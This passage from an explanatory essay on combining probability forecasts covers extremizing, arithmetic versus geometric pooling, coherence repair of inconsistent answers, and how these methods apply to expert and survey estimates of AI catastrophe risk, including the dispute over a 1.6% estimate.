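The answer was yes for 36% of the questions, and always forecasting 36% would have given a Brier penalty of 0.230 and a logarithmic penalty of 0.652. All three rules did far better, with only small differences between them. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the arithmetic mean more than switching to the geometric mean of odds did. In a similar comparison on the latest 330 questions, the Brier penalties were even closer, at 0.094 for the mean, 0.091 for the median and 0.090 for the geometric mean of odds.

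The rules also performed about equally well in an experiment David Seaver reported in 1978, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions. Their probabilities stayed between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two kinds of mean seldom differ much.

The ranking of pooling rules can depend heavily on the forecasters, as one result from Metaculus shows. In an early comparison, the best of the simple rules was the geometric mean of the raw probabilities, without the rescaling that makes an event and its complement sum to 100%. It did best because Metaculus users tended to overestimate how often the answer would be yes, and leaving out the rescaling lowers every pooled probability a little. If the site had worded each question the other way round, the same rule would have made the bias worse. The rule no longer had an advantage when the comparison was later rerun.

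There is less evidence on pooling machine forecasts. Averaging one language-model system's forecasts with those of a human crowd gave a better Brier score than either had alone. The study did not test extremizing, so the result supports averaging but does not show which pooling rule is best.

### Why averages end up too close to the middle

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that if several forecasters are each calibrated but don't always agree, a weighted arithmetic mean of their forecasts can't be calibrated unless one forecaster has all the weight.

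Suppose a factory has an accident in one year out of ten, and two inspectors each run a separate test at the start of the year. Each test gives a warning in 60% of the years with an accident and in 10% of the years without one, and the two tests are independent given whether an accident is coming. An inspector who gets a warning should say 40%, and one who doesn't should say 4.7%. Both inspectors are then calibrated, but their average isn't:

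| Warnings | Average of the two forecasts | How often an accident follows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| One | 22.4% | 22.9% |
| Two | 40% | 80% |

The proof is short. Let p and q be the two forecasts, let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let m be the weighted mean wp + (1 − w)q. Among all the occasions when a calibrated forecaster says p, the event happens a fraction p of the time. Over many questions, the average of p × y must therefore equal the average of p², and likewise for q. If m were calibrated too, the average of m × y would equal the average of m². But it is larger by

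w(1 − w) × average of (p − q)²

This is zero only if one forecaster has all the weight or the two always agree. Since m is right on average, the excess means that events tend to happen more often than m when m is high and less often when m is low. A 2021 generalization covers every rule whose result lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts, so switching to the geometric mean of odds doesn't avoid the problem.

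The "middle" in this theorem is how often the event happens overall, which is 10% in the factory. Extremizing usually moves an estimate away from 50%, which is the right middle only for events that happen half the time. This would lower the inspectors' shared 40%, when it should be doubled to 80%.

The theorem assumes that forecasters are calibrated, and real ones may not be. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) offers an explanation that allows for errors. The first reason is that probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. If the best estimate is 99%, a forecaster who errs upwards can be wrong by at most one percentage point, while one who errs downwards can be wrong by many. So even when errors in both directions are equally common, they pull the arithmetic mean towards 50%. They don't affect the median of a large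 group, because half the answers still fall on each side of the best estimate.

The second reason is the usual one for extremizing, that forecasters who have only part of the evidence give cautious estimates. In a simple model, each forecaster multiplies the log-odds that her evidence suggests by some number c below 1. If c is 0.5, the analyst can undo this by extremizing with a factor of 1/c, or 2. Her caution may be exactly right given her evidence, but it pulls the median towards 50% as much as it pulls the mean.

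To test this, Baron and colleagues used the first year of a forecasting study with 1,973 participants, who answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each of 80 two-option questions, the researchers divided the forecasters into those who rated themselves more expert on the subject and those who rated themselves less so. They then searched for the extremizing factor that would have given the best Brier score.

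| Forecasters and rule | Penalty before extremizing | Best factor | Penalty after extremizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 0.187 | 2.43 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 0.176 | 1.78 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 0.196 | 3.08 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 0.184 | 2.34 | 0.153 |

The factors fit the explanation. The median needs less correction than the mean because only the second problem affects it. Forecasts from the more expert forecasters also need less correction, presumably because these forecasters think they are missing less information. The median predicts better than the mean before extremizing but worse after it.

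These improvements are probably larger than anyone could have achieved in advance, because Baron and colleagues chose each factor after seeing the answers to the same questions. They also left out one question they considered misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing does the most damage on such questions. The same researchers later found cases where the best factor was below 1, which moves the average toward 50%, presumably because those forecasters had been too extreme to begin with.

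### How far to extremize

Theory can help an analyst choose a factor without seeing the answers. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) looked for the factor that gives the best guarantee when the analyst doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps but does know the prior, the estimate that someone with none of their information would give. She takes the arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates and multiplies its distance from the prior by a factor that depends on the number of experts. The factor is 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3, about 1.73, for large groups.

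Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee is the share of a possible reduction in squared error that a rule is sure to achieve. The full reduction is the improvement over the prior that someone with all the experts' information would make. With five experts, following one at random achieves at least 20% of it, the plain mean at least 33.6%, and the extremized mean at least 41.2%. No method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 36%, so knowing the prior improves the guarantee more than finding a better average without it.

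All the figures for the mean depend on a condition called projective substitutes. Roughly, each expert's information must be worth less the more of the other experts' information is already known. The card players with the jack, queen and king don't meet this condition, because their cards are worth more together than apart. Even when the condition holds, one fixed factor is a compromise between fully shared and fully independent information. The guarantee also shrinks as the group grows. For a large group of n experts, it is about 2.6/n of the possible improvement, which is less than 0.2% for AI Impacts' 1,489 respondents.

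Neyman and Roughgarden's result is for quantities that can take any value, such as economic growth. The rule can give impossible answers when applied directly to probabilities. For example, with a prior of 50% and a mean of 18.3%, a factor of 1.73 gives minus 4.9%. Analysts who want to use the factor on probabilities therefore apply it to log-odds, which the theorem does not cover.

Extremizing by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor still worked well on the 899 Metaculus questions. The geometric mean of odds, with more weight on recent forecasts, had a log penalty of 0.370. Extremizing it away from 50% by their factor lowered the penalty to 0.351, almost the same as the 0.350 from the best factor found in hindsight. Extremizing away from 36%, the share of answers that were yes, lowered it to 0.340. Nobody could have known that share in advance, although the people running a forecasting site with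 a long history could make a reasonable guess.

The same data suggest that the geometric mean of odds beats the arithmetic mean mostly because it is more extreme. Extremizing each mean by the factor that suits it best reduces the gap in log penalty from 0.022 to 0.005. So the evidence that crowds are too cautious is much stronger than the evidence that log-odds are the right scale for averaging their forecasts.

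Extremizing can also make forecasts worse. In the early Metaculus comparison, a factor of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score of the geometric mean of odds but raised its log penalty from 0.370 to 0.386. For example, this factor lowers a pooled forecast of 10% to 0.4%. If the event doesn't happen, the log penalty falls by 0.10, and if it does, the penalty rises by 3.2. The change lowers the average log penalty only if events that the crowd puts at 10% happen less than about 3% of the time.

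A factor that improved a crowd's forecasts in the past may not improve them later. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards. One analyst repeatedly chose the factor that would have worked best on the previous 100 questions and used it on the next ones. Over about 200 recent questions, the results were almost the same as those of the plain geometric mean of odds or the median. Unless a crowd is perfectly calibrated, some factor will always improve its past forecasts, so finding one is weak evidence that it will help again.

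### Do the results carry over to AI catastrophe?

If AI researchers were like the more expert forecasters in Baron and colleagues' study, an analyst could use that study's factors to correct AI Impacts' 2024 survey figures, lowering the mean from 18.3% to 2.6% and the median from 10% to 2.0%. Both corrections assume a prior of 50%, as all ordinary extremizing does, so the closeness of the two results doesn't confirm them. Applying Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for large groups to the log-odds changes a pooled 10% to 2.2% if the prior is 50%, but to 39% if the prior is 1%.

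An analyst can get a prior for Metaculus questions from the record of past answers, but no such record exists for AI catastrophe, and people who disagree about the risk often disagree about the prior too. Some compare advanced AI with earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, and others compare it with the arrival of a more capable species.

The questions in Baron and colleagues' study were open for an average of 56 days, while AI Impacts' general question has no time limit. Over a few weeks, one forecaster may read a local newspaper and another may notice a new opinion poll, and these separate discoveries justify moving the average outwards. That justification is much weaker for AI risk experts, who share most of their evidence.

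The tests are least informative about very low probabilities, where the choice of rule matters most. The Metaculus comparison used forecasts between 1% and 99%, so it can't show whether the geometric mean of odds lowers the pooled figure too far when an expert says 0.1% or a respondent types 0. Testing that would take thousands of questions, because events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 0.1% happen only about once in a thousand times.

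Even choosing between 18.3% and 10% would require a long record of outcomes. Suppose events of this kind really happened 10% of the time. Under the Brier score, a rule that always gave 10% would need about 200 independent questions to beat one that always gave 18.3% by two standard errors. AI catastrophe is only one question. If it happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts, and if it hasn't happened by 2100, the rule that gave the lowest number will score best.

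*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes one-size-fits-all methods, such as simple averaging, from customized methods, which need data on past performance. Extremizing by a fitted factor is a customized method. An analyst could borrow a factor from short-range questions about AI, but that would assume experts are cautious in the same way about next year's benchmark scores and human extinction.

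The tests do provide evidence that the arithmetic mean tends to be too high when the best estimate is low and people's answers are noisy. This bias doesn't depend on anyone having private evidence. It is a reason to suspect that noisy answers account for part of the gap between the survey's mean of 18.3% and its median of 10%. How much they account for depends on whether the quarter of respondents who gave at least 25% were guessing. If many of them were, the median is probably the better guide to what the researchers' evidence supports. If they meant what they said, the gap reflects a real disagreement, and no result from Metaculus can show which side is right.

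## Is averaging over people the same as averaging over hypotheses?

Suppose a person is unsure which of several hypotheses is true. If the hypotheses are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, coherence requires her to take the arithmetic mean of the probabilities they imply, weighted by how likely she thinks each hypothesis is. Coherence does not require an analyst to combine several people's opinions this way. The two tasks are easy to confuse because both start with a list of probabilities, and this confusion was central to a 2022 dispute over an AI risk estimate of 1.6%.

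### One person with several hypotheses

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two bags of 100 balls, then draws a ball from the chosen bag. One bag has 1 red ball and the other has 10. The chance of red is 5.5%, because all 200 balls are equally likely to be drawn and 11 of them are red. Taking the geometric mean of the two bags' odds gives 3.2%. A bookmaker who trusted that figure would charge 3.2 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on red. If he sold one ticket per round, over 1,000 rounds he would take in about $32 and pay out about $55.

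The general rule is the law of total probability. If C is a catastrophe and H₁ to Hₙ are the hypotheses, then

P(C) = P(H₁) × P(C given H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(C given Hₙ)

This holds because exactly one hypothesis is true. The probability of C is therefore the sum of the probabilities of "C and H₁", "C and H₂" and so on, each of which is the probability of the hypothesis times the probability of C if that hypothesis is true. The formula looks like a linear pool, but its weights are the person's own credences in the hypotheses, so they change with the evidence and nobody gets to choose them. If the first ball is red and goes back into its bag, the bag with ten red balls becomes ten times as likely as the other, and the chance that the next ball from the same bag is red rises to 9.2%.

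The law also applies to forecasts that rest on incompatible assumptions, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's medians for slow and rapid AI progress. Even forecasters who recommend the geometric mean of odds as the default for pooling experts make an exception for such cases.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a reader who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, without knowing which to trust. If she treats the experts like the two bags, she gets 5.5%. But an expert's estimate is usually already an average over hypotheses. Suppose both experts think the risk is 90% if advanced AI is hard to control and zero if it is easy. One gives "hard" a probability of 1 in 90, which makes her overall estimate 1%, and the other gives it 1 in 9, which makes his 10%. Neither 1% nor 10% is the risk under either hypothesis. By the law, the reader's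 estimate should be 90% times her own credence in "hard", but the law doesn't determine how the experts' opinions should affect that credence.

### The 1.6% estimate

Bates entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making foundation that wanted to test its views on AI. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if anyone invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. Bates, whose background is in health economics, argued for about 1.6%.

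The estimate uses a six-step argument from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith. Bates adapted the steps to the contest's question, which was about an AI that escapes human control, and put them to 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
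| AGI that does what people want is much harder to build than attractive AGI that doesn't | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gains access to the means to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The averages are geometric means of odds, and their product is 18.7%. Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, and those estimates averaged 23.2%.

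Bates argued that multiplying the averages hides how uncertain the steps are. Bates therefore picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers to make a "synthetic" forecast, and repeated this 5,000 times. About 51% of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher. Their arithmetic mean was about 9.7%, and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which was also below their median.

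The synthetic forecasts are mostly low because a single low answer makes the product low, and no high answer can raise it again. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

Critics objected to taking a geometric mean across possible worlds. Bates had described the synthetic forecasts as worlds we might be living in, and concluded that we probably live in one where the risk is below 3%. But if there is a 5% chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is already more than 1.6%. On this reading, the law of total probability requires the arithmetic mean, 9.7%.

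The reply was that the inputs were people's forecasts, and that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for those. This is a fair defence of the rule, but it weakens the conclusion about worlds. If the 5,000 numbers are forecasts, 51% is the share of forecasts below 3%, not the probability that the real risk is below 3%. The synthetic forecasts are also odd, because most combine answers from several people and match nobody's opinion. In fact, almost every respondent put the overall risk above 1.6%.

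Differences between people's estimates are a poor guide to how uncertain any one of them is. Suppose all 42 respondents had put the overall risk at 50%. Some might think the outcome depends on luck, while others might think AI is equally likely to be easy to control, with a 1% risk, or nearly impossible to control, with a 99% risk. The survey would show no spread, even though the second group is unsure whether the risk is 1% or 99%.

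Bates took the method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations if the universe should contain so many. Suppose a coin toss decided whether there would be ten billion civilizations or none. The expected number is five billion, but finding none would be no surprise, since that has a 50% probability. The mean is misleading here because it averages numbers of civilizations. The 50% is also an arithmetic mean, but of probabilities, since the chance of finding none is 100% on one result of the toss and 0% on the other. So the example gives no reason to avoid the arithmetic mean for averaging probabilities.

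Bates accepted that readers could dispute whether 1.6% gave the right betting odds, and considered the distribution more important than any single figure. A distribution over hypotheses can be useful. Someone betting on the two bags would pay to look inside the chosen one, and a government might pay to find out whether AI is easy to control. But until they look, they should still use the weighted arithmetic mean as their probability.

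The same applies to doubts about the six steps themselves. Someone might give 80% to Carlsmith's account, with a risk of 1.6%, and 20% to a rival account on which many things have to go right to avoid catastrophe, with a risk of 50%. Her overall figure would be 11.3%, with 10 percentage points of it coming from the rival account.

The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a 2023 contest held by another foundation, Open Philanthropy. The prize doesn't settle the dispute, since Schukraft wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and sometimes liked a clear case for a conclusion they rejected.

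### Averaging the steps or the totals

A separate objection was that the computer drew the answers to different steps independently, as if a person's answer to one step had no connection with her answer to the next. Suppose there are only two steps. One expert gives both 90%, so her total is 81%, and another gives both 10%, so his total is 1%. The result depends on when the analyst averages:

| Method | Probability of catastrophe |
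|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the two totals | 41% |
| Average each step, then multiply | 25% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the two totals | 17% |

Drawing each step's probability separately produces four equally likely forecasts: 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their arithmetic mean is 25%, the same as the product of the averaged steps, and their geometric mean of odds is 12.5%. The two 9% forecasts combine one expert's optimism about one step with the other expert's pessimism about the other step, a combination neither expert believes.

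Each expert can correctly multiply her own answers, because each answer assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The error comes from using the original weights to average the experts' answers for the second step. Suppose a reader thinks one of the two experts is right and gives each of them a 50% chance. If the first step happens, the expert who gave it 90% becomes nine times as credible as the one who gave it 10%. The reader's probability for the second step is then 82%, not the 50% that the original weights would give, and 50% × 82% is 41%. This matches the average of the two experts' totals, as it must if she is coherent.

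The gap widens with more steps. If the same two experts gave 90% and 10% to each of six steps, the mean of their overall probabilities would be 26.6%, but averaging each step first would give 1.56%.

Bates's survey shows the same effect with real answers. Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable:

| What the analyst averages | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
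|---|---|---|
| Each step, before multiplying | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Each respondent's own total | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| The synthetic forecasts | 9.7% | 1.6% |

When the arithmetic mean is used throughout, the synthetic forecasts give the same result as multiplying the averaged steps, because the mean of a product equals the product of the means when the draws are independent. Uncertainty about the steps therefore doesn't lower the overall probability. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from applying the geometric mean of odds to the products instead of the steps. It pulls the averages up for the steps, where most answers are high, and pulls the average down for the products, where most are low.

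Keeping each respondent's answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.7% to 17.3%, presumably because people who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". But the respondents' own totals still have a geometric mean of odds of only 2.3%, so independent sampling explains little of why the headline figure is low. A few very low answers matter more, since leaving out the most extreme answers to each step, including the lowest tenth, raises the synthetic geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%.

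Mixing answers from different people is sometimes sensible. If an engineer understands the first step and a political scientist understands the second, a reader might take one answer from each and multiply them. She might also break the link between a person's answers if it came only from a habit of choosing high or low numbers. But if the link reflects a view about AI that makes several steps likely together, breaking it discards part of what the person believes.

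### When one expert is right

A reader can treat a panel of experts as a list of hypotheses if she thinks exactly one expert is right. Her probability of catastrophe is then the average of the experts' probabilities, each weighted by her credence that the expert is right. For the five-expert panel, this average is 23.2% if she considers all five equally likely to be right.

For an example where this clearly works, suppose two engineers calculate whether a bridge will collapse under a truck. One says 50% and the other says one in a billion. The driver learns that one of them used the wrong load table, but not which one. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and he should stay off the bridge. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 32,000, which might lead him to cross. The second engineer's figure is so low only because she assumes her table is the right one. If she had already allowed for the chance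 of using the wrong table and still said one in a billion, her answer would deserve much more attention.

For AI risk, treating the panel this way requires three assumptions. The first is that there is a right probability for an expert to find. A prediction of "yes" is right if catastrophe happens, but a probability of 20% would have to be right in some other sense. It could be right if there were a real 20% chance of catastrophe, like the chance of drawing a red ball from a bag in which one ball in five is red. It could also be right if the evidence supported exactly one probability, as the uniqueness thesis holds, and that probability were 20%.

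The second assumption is that once the reader knew which expert was right, the others' opinions would no longer matter to her. This fails when the experts hold separate pieces of evidence. The two factory inspectors who each got a warning were both right to say 40%, but any average over "which inspector is right" is still 40%, while the two warnings together justified 80%.

The third assumption is that the weights are the reader's credences after she has heard all the answers, since an answer may itself be a reason to doubt the person who gave it. With equal weights, she has to believe that the probability that a view is right equals the share of the panel that holds it.

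AI experts share most of their evidence, so the second assumption is less of a problem for them than for the inspectors. It is harder to know why they disagree. If they belong to opposing camps and only one camp has understood the problem, the arithmetic mean is appropriate. If their answers are scattered symmetrically around the right one in log-odds, the geometric mean of odds is better. For the five-expert panel, the arithmetic mean gives 23.2% and the geometric mean of odds gives 6.1%. A reader who finds the two explanations equally plausible is again unsure between two hypotheses, so she has to take the arithmetic mean of the two results, 14.7%.

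## What if the experts' own answers are inconsistent?

The pooling rules so far assume that each expert's credences are coherent, but people who fill in forecasting questionnaires often contradict themselves. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of various disasters. One participant later recalled that some forecasters had given an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Those answers are incoherent, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. The participant also recalled that another forecaster had estimated that fewer than 100 future humans would ever live, perhaps thinking in billions.

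An analyst can discard inconsistent answers, average them as they are, or adjust them to be consistent before averaging. The best choice depends on the cause of the inconsistency.

### Contradictions, framing effects and different questions

A person who gives an event a 3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 1% chance by 2050 is strictly incoherent, since no probability function can assign both numbers. Most of the well-known inconsistencies in AI surveys are instead between groups of people who answered different versions of a questionnaire.

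In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being met. They gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents who named years put the 50% date 17 years away, and those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Both formats ask for points on the same curve of probability over time, so the gap is a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how a question is put rather than what it is about. Each respondent saw only one format, but the researchers assigned the formats at random, so many people would presumably have contradicted themselves if they had answered both.

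The tournament's organizers found a far larger effect among the public. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up with the same sample, the organizers showed people examples of very unlikely events and had them answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the examples and how much from the format. Averaging the two medians doesn't resolve the inconsistency, since their arithmetic mean is 2.5% and the geometric mean of their odds is about 1 in 17,000. Most of these people probably had no definite probability in mind and picked a number that sounded small in the format they were given. Superforecasters and AI researchers have more practice with probabilities, so the effect on them is likely to be much weaker, but even an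 effect a thousandth as large would divide an estimate by 750.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is harder to classify. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to outperform people at every task, and others when machines will be able to do so in every occupation. Portfolio reported that in the 2024 survey, the forecast probability reached 50% in 2042 for tasks and in 2098 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The occupation date should therefore be no later than the task date. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the occupation date was more than sixty years later.

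*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out that AI Impacts chose at random which of the two questions each respondent got, so this gap also lies between groups. But here the two questions may have meant different things to respondents. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they mention two differences. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation group had also first estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and then did the same for a job they expected to be among the last. Thinking about such a job may well have led them to choose a later date for all jobs.

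Both questions told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Even so, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If people who study these surveys can read the question that way, some respondents probably did too, and their later date for full automation is then consistent with their other answer.

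*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* takes the gap as a sign that the experts weren't thinking carefully. That seems hasty for the answers about tasks and occupations. The difference between 17 and 34 years is better evidence of carelessness, because both groups were given the same definition. Answers about extinction have been steadier. According to AI Impacts, three of four differently worded questions about outcomes of that kind had a median of 5% in 2023, and the fourth had a median of 10%. This is some reassurance about wording, but similar medians can't show whether each respondent's own answers are consistent.

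### Finding the nearest coherent answers

Suppose an expert gives 10% to catastrophe and 80% to no catastrophe. Her answers sum to 90%, so at least one of them has to change. The usual repair is to find the coherent pair closest to what she said. Every coherent pair has the form p and 1 − p, and its squared distance from her answers is

(p − 0.1)² + (1 − p − 0.8)² = (p − 0.1)² + (0.2 − p)²

This is smallest halfway between 0.1 and 0.2, so her repaired answers are 15% and 85%. The repair splits the missing ten points equally. An equal split also works for any other list of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes, unless it would push an answer below zero, in which case the analyst sets that answer to zero and adjusts the others. For the person who gave 3% by 2030 and 1% by 2050, the nearest coherent answers are 2% and 2%.

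Repairing one person's answers is much like pooling several people's. The expert's 80% for no catastrophe implies a second estimate of 20% for catastrophe, alongside the stated 10%. Minimizing squared distance gives the arithmetic mean of the two, 15%. Other measures of distance can give different results. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated separately for each event and then summed. Depending on the direction of the divergence, this gives either 15% or the geometric mean of the odds, which is 14.3%. Rescaling 10 and 80 to sum to 100 gives 11.1%.

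The same paper works out which inequalities a coherent set of answers has to satisfy. For two events, the probability that both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one, or lower than zero or the sum of the two probabilities minus 1. Once an analyst has the full list of inequalities, finding the coherent answers nearest to the experts' own is a standard optimization problem. The difficulty is the number of events. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 specific tasks, which gives about 550 billion possible combinations of tasks that are and aren't feasible by a given date. With that many events, an analyst may have to settle for making small groups of related answers coherent.

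Analyses of surveys about timing often correct inconsistent answers without readers noticing. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how raw answers become a published forecast in two steps. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's years and probabilities, then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement calls. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, whose cumulative probability can only rise over time. If a respondent had given a higher probability for an earlier date than for a later one, the fitted curve would have removed the contradiction, and readers couldn't have detected it from the published average.

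### Betting against a language model

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures incoherence by how much money someone could make from it. It treats a model's probabilities as prices in a market run by a formula. A trader who moves an event's price from q to p receives ln(p/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. (One of these is negative, so an ordinary trade is a gamble.)

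Suppose a model gives the same 10% and 80% as the expert. A trader can move the price of catastrophe to p and the price of no catastrophe to 1 − p. The total profit is then

- ln(p/0.1) + ln(p/0.2) if there is a catastrophe
- ln((1 − p)/0.9) + ln((1 − p)/0.8) if there isn't

The two are equal, at about 0.02, when p is 14.3%, which is again the probability given by the geometric mean of the odds. With a market subsidy of one dollar, the trader makes about two cents whatever happens. The paper counts a guaranteed profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check, so the model fails.

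The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. If a model's two answers imply probabilities of 45% and 55% for the same event, the profit is 0.01 and the model only just fails. If they imply 0.1% and 10.1%, the gap is still ten points, but the profit is 0.086. This seems right for extinction, since the second probability is about a hundred times the first.

Checks like these suit language models because a researcher can ask a model many related questions in separate sessions, where it has no earlier answers to match. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* averages five runs of the survey question for each model, which reduces random variation but doesn't test whether answers to related questions are consistent. A model could give the same answer all five times and still give an incompatible answer when asked for the probability that humanity survives and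 keeps control.

### Many judges who answer different questions

Respondents to a long survey seldom all answer the same questions, so the analyst may have to pool their answers and make them consistent at the same time. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed a method for this in 2006, the coherent approximation principle, and Joel Predd and colleagues developed it further in 2008. Each judge gives probabilities for the events she was asked about. The analyst then looks for the coherent set of probabilities that minimizes the sum of squared changes to all the judges' answers.

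Suppose one judge gives extinction 8%, and two others give 4% and 6% to a broader catastrophe that includes extinction. No judge is incoherent, because each answered only one question. But the averages are 8% for extinction and 5% for catastrophe, and extinction can't be more likely than a catastrophe that includes it. The closest coherent solution gives both events 6%, the mean of all three answers.

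*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* gives a statistical interpretation of the method. If each answer is a coherent probability plus random noise of the same typical size, the least-squares solution is the set of coherent probabilities most likely to have produced the answers. That assumption fits slips and rough guesses, but not answers from people who understood the questions differently.

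Correcting the inconsistency in the 2023 automation forecasts could produce a misleading number. The 1,714 people asked about tasks gave a pooled probability of 50% by 2047. The 774 people asked about occupations gave one between 10% and 50%. Suppose it was 20%. If the analyst requires the probability for occupations to be at least as high as the probability for tasks, the coherent approximation principle sets both to about 41%. This is a sensible compromise if both groups were estimating the same date. But if the occupation group was thinking about when firms would actually replace their staff, 41% doesn't answer either group's question.

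An analyst with several incoherent experts must also decide when to repair their credences. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), Pettigrew compares repairing each expert's credences before pooling, pooling before repairing, and a one-step method that picks the coherent credences with the smallest weighted average distance from the experts' credences.

With squared distance and linear pooling, these methods usually give the same result. Suppose one expert gives 10% and 80% for an event and its complement, and another gives 50% and 60%. Repairing each expert's answers first gives 15% and 85% for the first expert and 45% and 55% for the second, which average to 30% and 70%. Averaging the raw answers also gives 30% and 70%, which is already coherent. The one-step method gives the same result because, by the variance identity, the coherent pair nearest to the experts' mean also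 has the smallest average squared distance from the experts' answers. The order can matter only when a repair lowers a probability to zero.

Repairing first and pooling first give different results if the analyst repairs using squared distance but pools geometrically. For the same two experts, repairing first gives a 27.5% probability of catastrophe, and pooling first gives 26.5%. If she repairs by rescaling instead, she gets 24.4% in either order. So the method of repair should match the pooling rule.

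### What repair does for accuracy

The main argument for repair is that it lowers the Brier penalty whatever happens. The expert's two answers together score as follows:

| Answers | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 80% | 0.050 | 1.450 |
| 15% and 85% | 0.045 | 1.445 |

On a graph with one answer on each axis, the coherent pairs form a straight line, and the two possible truths (0 and 1, or 1 and 0) are its ends. Moving to the nearest coherent pair means moving at right angles to that line. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to either truth falls by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.005 here. With more events, the line becomes a solid shape with flat sides, and the penalty falls by at least the square of the distance moved. Incoherent answers are therefore dominated, meaning some alternative scores better in every possible case. Coherent answers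 are never dominated under the Brier score, because a person who holds them expects any alternative to do worse.

*Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) examines whether this carries over to infinitely many forecasts. Suppose someone is sure that a catastrophe will come eventually but gives each particular year a probability of zero. If she sold bets at those prices, she would give away a ticket on every year and be certain to pay out on one, so she would do better not to bet at all. But under the Brier score she isn't dominated. Her penalty is 1 whichever year the catastrophe comes. A rival could beat that in every case only by giving every year more than some fixed positive probability, and over infinitely many years that would make the rival's penalty infinite.

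The dominance argument guarantees little for a real survey. The expert's improvement is only 0.005 on a penalty of 0.05 or 1.45, and it is guaranteed only for her answers taken together. If there is no catastrophe, repairing her answers raises the penalty on her probability of catastrophe from 0.01 to 0.0225, and the improvement comes entirely from her other answer. A journalist who quotes only the probability of catastrophe would then have done better with the unrepaired 10%.

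Incoherence may be more useful as a sign of carelessness. In 2011 Guanchun Wang and colleagues proposed giving less weight to judges whose answers need more repair. If the expert who answered 10% and 80% is pooled with a coherent colleague who answered 40% and 60%, their repaired probabilities of catastrophe average 27.5% with equal weights. Giving the incoherent expert half her colleague's weight raises the average to 31.7%. Unlike weights based on track records, these can be calculated without known outcomes, which makes them attractive for a question like AI catastrophe.

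But a respondent can be incoherent only if she answers logically connected questions, so weighting by coherence would favour people who skipped most of the survey. It would also favour anyone who answers 0% for every disaster at every date, since those answers never conflict. Coherent answers can still be far from the truth. An expert who gives 90% to catastrophe and 10% to its absence is coherent, but if there is no catastrophe, her penalty will be 1.62, more than thirty times that of the colleague whose answers summed to 90%.

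## Does discussion do better than averaging?

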